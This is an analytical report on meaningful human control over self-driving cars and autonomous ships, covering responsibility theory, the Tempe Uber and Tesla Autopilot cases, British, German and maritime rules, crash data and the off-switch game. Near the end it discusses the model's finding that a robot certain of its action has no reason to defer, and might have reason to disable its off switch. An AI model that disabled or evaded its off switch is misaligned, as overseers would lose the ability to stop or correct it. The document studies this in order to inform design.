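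The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Whether it does depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies by detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The reason for not hitting a pedestrian is the same wherever she crosses, but the software in Uber's test car made no allowance for people outside crosswalks. The car therefore failed to track that reason on every drive through Tempe, including those without incident.

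The *tracing* condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. With a machine, responsibility may trace back to a different person, such as the manager who decided that one operator per car was enough.

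The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon. In this case, nobody meets the condition.

### Why nobody has to hold the wheel

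Engineers usually describe control as a causal relation, in which the controller acts and the machine responds. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with tracking, the degree to which the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons and aims. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot influence how it lands, but still has to answer for relying on it. Similarly, a company that sends out an empty self-driving taxi has to answer for relying on it, even if the company does not control how it drives.

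A person can operate the controls without having meaningful control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a lamp lights up is in the loop but has little idea what she is approving. A takeover request one second before a collision does not give a driver meaningful control either.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that in this theory the "system" includes the machine and the people, roads and laws around it. A supervised car can therefore meet the tracking condition with its driver's help. In the San Antonio crash, neither the Ford nor its distracted driver responded to the stopped Honda. Tracing was weak too, because Ford's engineers knew that the cruise control ignored stationary cars at that speed, but the owner's manual did not state this explicitly. One could reply that the driver only needed to know that the car might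 fail at any time. Kozlovski notes that the theory, by design, leaves open how much a person has to understand.

A robotaxi can track human reasons with nobody in the driver's seat, for example by waiting for a cyclist. Waymo's cars failed to do this when they drove into closed motorway lanes. The tracing condition requires someone at the company to understand how the cars behave at roadworks and accept that the workers there might blame them personally. A remote agent who answers one question about one school bus does not meet this condition just by being the last person involved.

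A crewless ship can be under meaningful human control even if it follows the collision rules all night without an order from anyone. But if it locks out an operator ashore who wants it to avoid a ferry, it is no longer responding to a reason that matters. Naming the operator as master in the ship's documents does not satisfy the tracing condition unless she has the training and information to judge what the ship can do.

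This partly resolves a problem that Friedman (2026) raises in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. A late draft of the MASS Code defined autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention, but also required human oversight, and Friedman doubted whether a function could meet both descriptions. It can if oversight means that someone understands the function, is responsible for it and can step in, without having to approve each change of course.

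### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. They suggest that a car should follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

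Elliot Slade, the Waymo passenger whose taxi drove through roadworks with police behind it, had an excellent reason for wanting it to stop. A car should respond to a reason like his but ignore a passenger who wants it to speed because they are late for a flight. Somebody has to decide which reasons the car should respond to before the theory can classify its behaviour as good or bad tracking.

Kozlovski raises the further problem that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action, even when everyone agrees on what they are. A robotaxi at a red light with an ambulance behind it could edge over the line to make room, or stay put to protect people on the crossing. If the reasons are evenly balanced, two cars could do opposite things and both track them. A manufacturer could also cite such a balance to excuse almost any choice. It would help to make the company record in advance which policy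 it has chosen and who approved it, so that at least one person can explain the decision.

### Can anyone measure it?

Researchers have tried to make the conditions specific enough to test. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes four levels of reasons: moral (respecting the rules), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). Tactical reasons are fairly easy to check, because a researcher can ask drivers whether a lane change was as smooth as they wanted. *Meaningful human control* (2021) turns both conditions into requirements for designers.

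*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road in a simulator. The drivers controlled only the steering, and the speed stayed at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated trials, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In four of these trials, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel. In the other four, the software gave up control when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and began to take it back after the driver had eased off for a second. After each trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10.

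The more drivers and the software pulled against each other, the less drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance in the direction they wanted improved it. This supports the idea that a car can measure part of a driver's sense of control through the steering wheel.

The study falls well short of measuring control itself. The drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's student and research community, and George and colleagues present the results only as preliminary evidence for their method. The software failed about once every 103 seconds, and the instructions told drivers that it might, so they had far more reason to pay attention than someone on a quiet motorway. The ratings also record what drivers felt, and a driver can feel in control of a car whose limits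 she has misunderstood, which is when tracing fails. A better test of her understanding might be to ask her what the car will do about a stationary vehicle ahead, then compare her answer with what it does.

Testers could use matched scenes to examine tracking. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating whether driving models that process both images and language respond to reasons. A simple test of any driving software might use 200 pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. In 100 pairs, the detail should change how the car drives, as when a line of cones closes its lane. In the other 100, it should not, as when a parked van is a different colour. A car that slows down for everything would do well on the first 100 pairs and badly on the rest. People would still have to choose the details, and so decide whose reasons count.

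### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in practice, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over the system. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that they could have saved. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace that type of tube on the model. Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time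 to take over, so a failed handover can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

Moral crumple zones don't form after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes.

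Experiments on blame give her theory mixed support. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants blamed machine drivers substantially, often as much as human drivers in similar roles. According to research summarised in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because the humans seem less able to control the car. But some participants blamed the occupants of fully automated cars because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm. Participants in such experiments read a tidy description of what happened, unlike the public, who hear about a real crash in fragments.

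*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes the concern that the nearest operator, such as a safety driver or an offshore remote operator, becomes a "liability sink" because she is often the easiest person to sue. However, a victim with large medical bills has a good reason to sue the company instead, since it can pay.

### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

The response to Elaine Herzberg's death began much as Elish would predict. Within days, before investigators had published anything about the software, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the operator were possible. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent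 homicide on 15 September 2020.

Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of the story, claiming that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the television show played, Fox News reported. The claim never went to a jury because she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the offence as an "undesignated felony", which a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour.

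The case partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Only Vasquez, the person closest to the crash, was prosecuted, although federal investigators had also criticised Uber and the state of Arizona. But she had more control than the term suggests. The Arizona State Law Journal questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, yet the investigators thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. She bore real responsibility for not watching the road, but it was unfair that so little of the remaining responsibility fell on any other individual.

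The tracing condition helps to explain what went wrong earlier. Kozlovski points out that designating a safety driver as responsible does not by itself meet the condition, because she also needs suitable training and a system that makes the job feasible. Uber had given Vasquez no partner in the car and little supervision. A prosecutor has to decide whether she broke the law, and can conclude that she did without considering whether it was reasonable to give her the job.

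### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

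Tesla has defended itself in Autopilot cases by blaming the driver. This worked in the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on the system. In their case, the court largely rejected Tesla's attempt to avoid a trial and held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

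In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the sums Tesla must pay.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |

The compensation comes to $42.6 million. If that is Tesla's 33% share, the jury put the total loss at about $129 million. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of repaying a loss, make up 82% of Tesla's bill, so the company received a very large penalty even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

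The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and in November was still asking it to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The division of fault is therefore not final.

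Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. A manufacturers' trade association supports the company and says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

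The main question is whether the product contributed to McGee's inattention. Research on complacency makes the plaintiffs' account plausible, but people also reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars, and no general study can establish what McGee would have done in one. The verdict at least shows that the nearest human does not always bear all the blame, though it took more than six years and a wealthy defendant to reach that result.

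### British and German answers

Legislators can assign responsibility before a crash instead of leaving it to a jury. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by creating new legal roles. A person who turns on an authorised self-driving feature becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but stays responsible for things like insurance. The immunity ends if the user ignores a request to take over and the time allowed runs out. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and a journey with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

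Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, Anna remains the driver even while the system drives. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she has to stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals her to, or when circumstances make it obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel while the system drives | User-in-charge, generally immune for how the car drives | Still the driver, but may look away |
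| Nobody at the wheel | Licensed operator | The vehicle's keeper, with a technical supervisor |
| Who compensates a victim first | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper's insurer, normally without proof of fault |

Suppose hail starts hitting the roof while Anna is reading, and the car issues no takeover request. In Britain she could probably keep reading without committing a driving offence. In Germany a court might decide that the hail was an obvious sign that she should take over. The German rule gives people a reason to use common sense, but it also leaves room for a moral crumple zone, because almost anything can look obvious after a crash. In both countries, insurance rules allow an injured cyclist to be compensated before anyone decides whether Anna was at fault.

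The British immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because it covers only features the government has authorised as self-driving. A person supervising a Level 2 car remains an ordinary driver, and the mismatch between control and blame is greatest in this arrangement. The Act does restrict marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself, which addresses one of the complaints against Tesla.

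### The master and the capability gap

The International Maritime Organization took a more traditional approach in its MASS Code by keeping a human master for every autonomous ship (II/8.7.3). Under the Code, software should also be traceable to the "entities" that develop, deploy or operate it (II/10.5). An entity can be a company, so this provision alone would not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires an individual who understands the system. The master is the obvious candidate, but may understand the system much less well than its developers.

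The result may be the capability gap that Leite Neves da Luz warns about, in which a master has a responsibility but lacks the means to meet it. She must answer for harm she could not have prevented, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody can properly answer for the harm. Unlike a moral crumple zone, which forms after an accident, a capability gap exists beforehand, so an official can look for it while approving the ship.

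Two articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) make this a legal as well as a practical matter. Article 94 requires a state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag, and to put each one in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. Leite Neves da Luz argues that the Convention does not require a master to command from the bridge, so a master ashore can be enough if she has real control. A state that approves a master who has no working means of intervening might be failing in its duty. But the Code is voluntary and creates no rules on liability, so breaching it would not settle who is liable.

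Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make ships' masters help people in danger at sea. A crewless container ship 30 nautical miles from a life raft could reach it in two hours at 15 knots, but its master, at a desk in another country, could still fail to help the people aboard the raft in several ways.

| What the master needs | How it could be missing |
|---|---|
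| Information | The cameras cannot pick out a low raft in heavy swell |
| Time | Alerts from three other ships delay her by an hour |
| Authority | Company rules forbid her to leave the planned route |
| Means | Nobody is on board to help exhausted people up the side |

The Code covers some of this. The company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority, and each ship should have rescue plans and equipment that work without a crew. It will be hard to design equipment that people can use unaided when they are exhausted or injured. Article 98 requires the master to go to a rescue only as far as may reasonably be expected of the master. A company could argue that little can be expected of a ship with no crew. If courts accepted this, the duty would weaken as crewless ships became more common.

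Investigators also have to be able to establish afterwards whether a master could have intervened. Leite Neves da Luz therefore treats the ship's records as part of human control. The logs should record what the master saw and when, what she ordered and what the ship did. If they record only that a qualified master was on duty, she will find it very hard to prove that she had no chance to intervene.

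## Whether a human should always have the last word

Under the MASS Code, every autonomous ship should have a master with the means to intervene, whereas a robotaxi's designers may give its passengers no controls. People disagree about which arrangement is better, partly because they disagree about how often a person who overrules the software is right.

### The case for permanent human authority

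The argument rests on three premises.

1. Every system will meet situations that its designers missed.
2. People can recognise some of those situations when the system cannot.
3. An override costs little while nobody uses it.

If all three are true, a designer who removes the override gives up some protection and gains almost nothing.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. Floods "stumped" Waymo's cars in Atlanta and the company suspended its service there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan, and found a number of previously unknown unsafe situations.

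The second premise requires only that people recognise some of these situations. Elliot Slade interpreted the police lights behind his Waymo better than its software did. But he was awake, alarmed and looking out of the window, and someone who has supervised a reliable system for months may be none of these.

The third premise is the weakest. An override needs hardware, and the people who may have to use it need regular practice. An unused override can also do harm, because designers may rely on it instead of fixing a fault. Uber let its test car delay braking by a second partly because an operator was there to take over.

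Another argument for human authority applies however well the software drives. When police close a road, they are giving an order, and a car should obey it even if its software correctly calculates that it could drive through without hitting anyone. This supports giving the police authority over the car, but not necessarily giving it to the passengers.

### The case against

People also overrule correct decisions, as a remote agent did when a Waymo had stopped for a school bus in Austin. They may also act too late, since a driver who needs three seconds to take over can do nothing about a collision one second away. Any channel that carries proper commands to a vehicle can also carry mistaken or forged ones.

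An opponent of permanent human authority can accept that people sometimes know better than the machine, and only has to show that an override would do more harm than good in some situations. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car may have a fault, but a toddler could hardly understand the fault, and it would be irresponsible to show her "a big red off switch".

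The best argument for giving people the last word is that a misused override, such as a toddler pressing the button, endangers only one car, while software that can overrule people can repeat one mistake across a whole fleet, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Who takes which side

Seafarers' organisations are among the firmest supporters of human authority. A draft proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), circulated in the Council of the European Union's *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), lists the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, the transport workers' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute as sponsors, alongside Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain. The draft makes the master responsible for the ship at all times and in every mode. It would leave whether one master may run several ships to be settled in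 the experience-building phase. However, it covers staffing and training and has no rule on whose command prevails when the master and the software disagree.

Road regulators are less consistent. UN rules let a driver override automated lane keeping, with narrow exceptions. In June 2026, however, the UN forum that writes them also allowed for vehicles with no driver controls. California accepts such vehicles if remote staff can stop them.

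Waymo and Aurora let remote staff advise the software but leave the driving decision to it, while Tesla allows remote driving at low speed as a last resort. Researchers tend to say that whether a human should have the last word depends on the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it depends on how well the person chooses, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a vehicle can be under meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel.

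### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

If software drives much better than people, there is less reason to let people overrule it. The best independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read companies' reports to the federal regulator of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that test. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

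| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate. A much larger share of the human driving was in Los Angeles, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the figure to 67%. The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it is almost worthless by itself.

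More recent figures come from Waymo itself, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. The comparison covers surface streets, so it can't settle the dispute over California's freeway ban.

Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than people driving the newest cars, according to a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Comparing Waymo with the newest cars addresses the objection that many human drivers have older cars with fewer safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on this research with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

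The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.28. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and about 48% below the IIHS one.

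Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a system "safe", and that comparing it with how well a person *could* drive would be a different test. Their judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective.

Empty cars make driverless crashes look less severe, because there is nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all American operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap.

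Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two were equally common. Sudden braking by driverless cars could explain part of this, although Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

Waymo's record does not apply to other systems. Autoware.Universe crashed about three times per 1,000 miles in the Michigan tests, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. But its robotaxis operate only on slow streets within a limited area, and the figure excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

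### Does a person with an override help?

A low crash rate shows that software can drive well with nobody at the wheel, but not whether an override would make the car even safer. Waymo's cars also already have remote staff to help them.

Human supervisors may have prevented some crashes that self-driving software would otherwise have caused. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting to the police, they coded the automated vehicle as the main contributor, or possibly so, in 4 of 53 crashes with a driver in the vehicle (8%) and 19 of 105 without one (18%). The difference could also be chance, and the groups include different companies and stages of testing. Because these are shares of crashes, a supervisor who braked abruptly and got hit from behind would lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

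Having the last word also does little good if the supervisor has stopped paying attention. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) associates the risk of inattention with Level 2 systems.

Automatic emergency braking is a more direct test, because the driver and the software are in the same car and use the same brakes. Uber probably did harm by switching off the Volvo's braking system before the Tempe crash, but that override was a company's decision rather than a driver's. The BlueCruise crashes are not evidence either way, because neither driver had switched off emergency braking.

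To judge whether drivers should always have the last word over emergency braking or lane keeping, researchers would need to compare crashes with the function on and off on similar roads, and establish how often the software was wrong when a driver overrode it. Counting how many drivers switch these functions off would not be enough, because a driver is right to turn off lane keeping when old road markings are making it pull her towards a barrier, but may not be right to do so because the chime annoys her.

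### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when a machine should let a person stop it. In their model, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a particular action is good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). The person can tell which case it is, but makes the wrong choice with probability *e*.

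| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Defer to a human who errs | 7 × (1 − *e*) − 6 × *e* = 7 − 13*e* |

Deferring is better than acting when 7 − 13*e* > 1, which means the human's error rate, *e*, is below about 0.46. Even someone only slightly more reliable than a coin toss is worth consulting, because the robot is often wrong and its mistakes are serious.

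The result changes when the software improves. If the action is good 99% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate. Deferring is then worthwhile only if she is right at least 98% of the time. But if the rare bad action does 500 units of harm instead of 20, she can be wrong up to about a third of the time. Reliable software therefore weakens the case for human authority much less when its remaining mistakes are catastrophic.

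Waiting for an answer also has a cost. If it is *c*, deferring in the original example pays only while

*e* < (6 − *c*) / 13

With a delay cost of 3, waiting for a person is worthwhile only if they are wrong no more than 23% of the time. At 6 or above, it isn't worthwhile even if they are never wrong. A ship in mid-ocean can usually wait several minutes with almost no harm, while a car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait at all.

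When a driver supervises a moving car, the software acts without waiting for her approval. Suppose she stops half of the bad actions in time and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones. In the original example, this raises the average value from 1 to 3.93. With the software that is right 99% of the time, and a loss of 20 again, the value rises only from 9.7 to 9.701. If complacency makes her catch fewer than half of this software's bad actions, her supervision does slightly more harm than good.

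Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether its action is good or bad. If the robot is certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This is a serious weakness in practice, because software can be certain and wrong. Uber's software kept placing Elaine Herzberg outside the car's path, so a rule that let it decide when to defer would not have protected her. Designers should set the rule for deferring, using evidence of how often the software and its supervisors have each been wrong.

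The model covers a single decision, with one robot and one human. It assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The model also uses a simple formula for human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, but a startled driver may well do worst when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the model to other patterns of error, calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic. The model also omits intruders who press the switch and people who are asleep when the robot asks.

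### Limited forms of authority

A designer can give a person some power over a vehicle without letting her override everything.

One option is to let people stop the vehicle but not steer it. A passenger could press a button that makes the car pull over, but could not swerve into another lane. This makes a mistaken override less harmful. Suppose, in the example with 99% reliable software, that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm instead of the full 10. The person can then be wrong about 17% of the time, instead of 2%, before the button does more harm than good. Germany's technical supervisors have a similar role.

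The arrangement works only where stopping is fairly safe. For a ship in a busy strait, the equivalent command should put the ship into a suitable fallback state, which may mean continuing on course. An intruder who could send a whole fleet of cars the stop command might block a city's streets, so a company should limit how many cars a single command can stop.

**Time-limited override** lets a person take over only if she has enough time to understand the situation. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each will meet in 12 minutes if they are six nautical miles apart, and in 4 minutes if they are two miles apart. A master who needs 10 minutes to reach the bridge and take charge could help in the first case but not the second. An operator already at the controls could help in both. The limit should therefore depend on both the distance and who is taking over.

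On the road, a time limit on overrides could stop a startled driver from undoing a swerve that would save her. But the car has to estimate the remaining time with the same sensors and software that may have caused the danger. In Tempe, the software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking. A strict time limit would have disabled the operator's brake pedal at that moment. A safer rule would restrict only steering and always leave the brake available.

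In **shared control**, the driver and the software both influence the steering continuously. This may keep the driver attentive, and it works well when the two roughly agree. When they disagree, a compromise can be worse than either choice. For example, if an obstacle is straight ahead and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the software steers 10 degrees right, averaging the two sends the car into the obstacle.

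A car with shared control still needs a rule for conflicts between the driver and the software. If the software gives up the steering when the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, the designer still has to choose how much force that takes.
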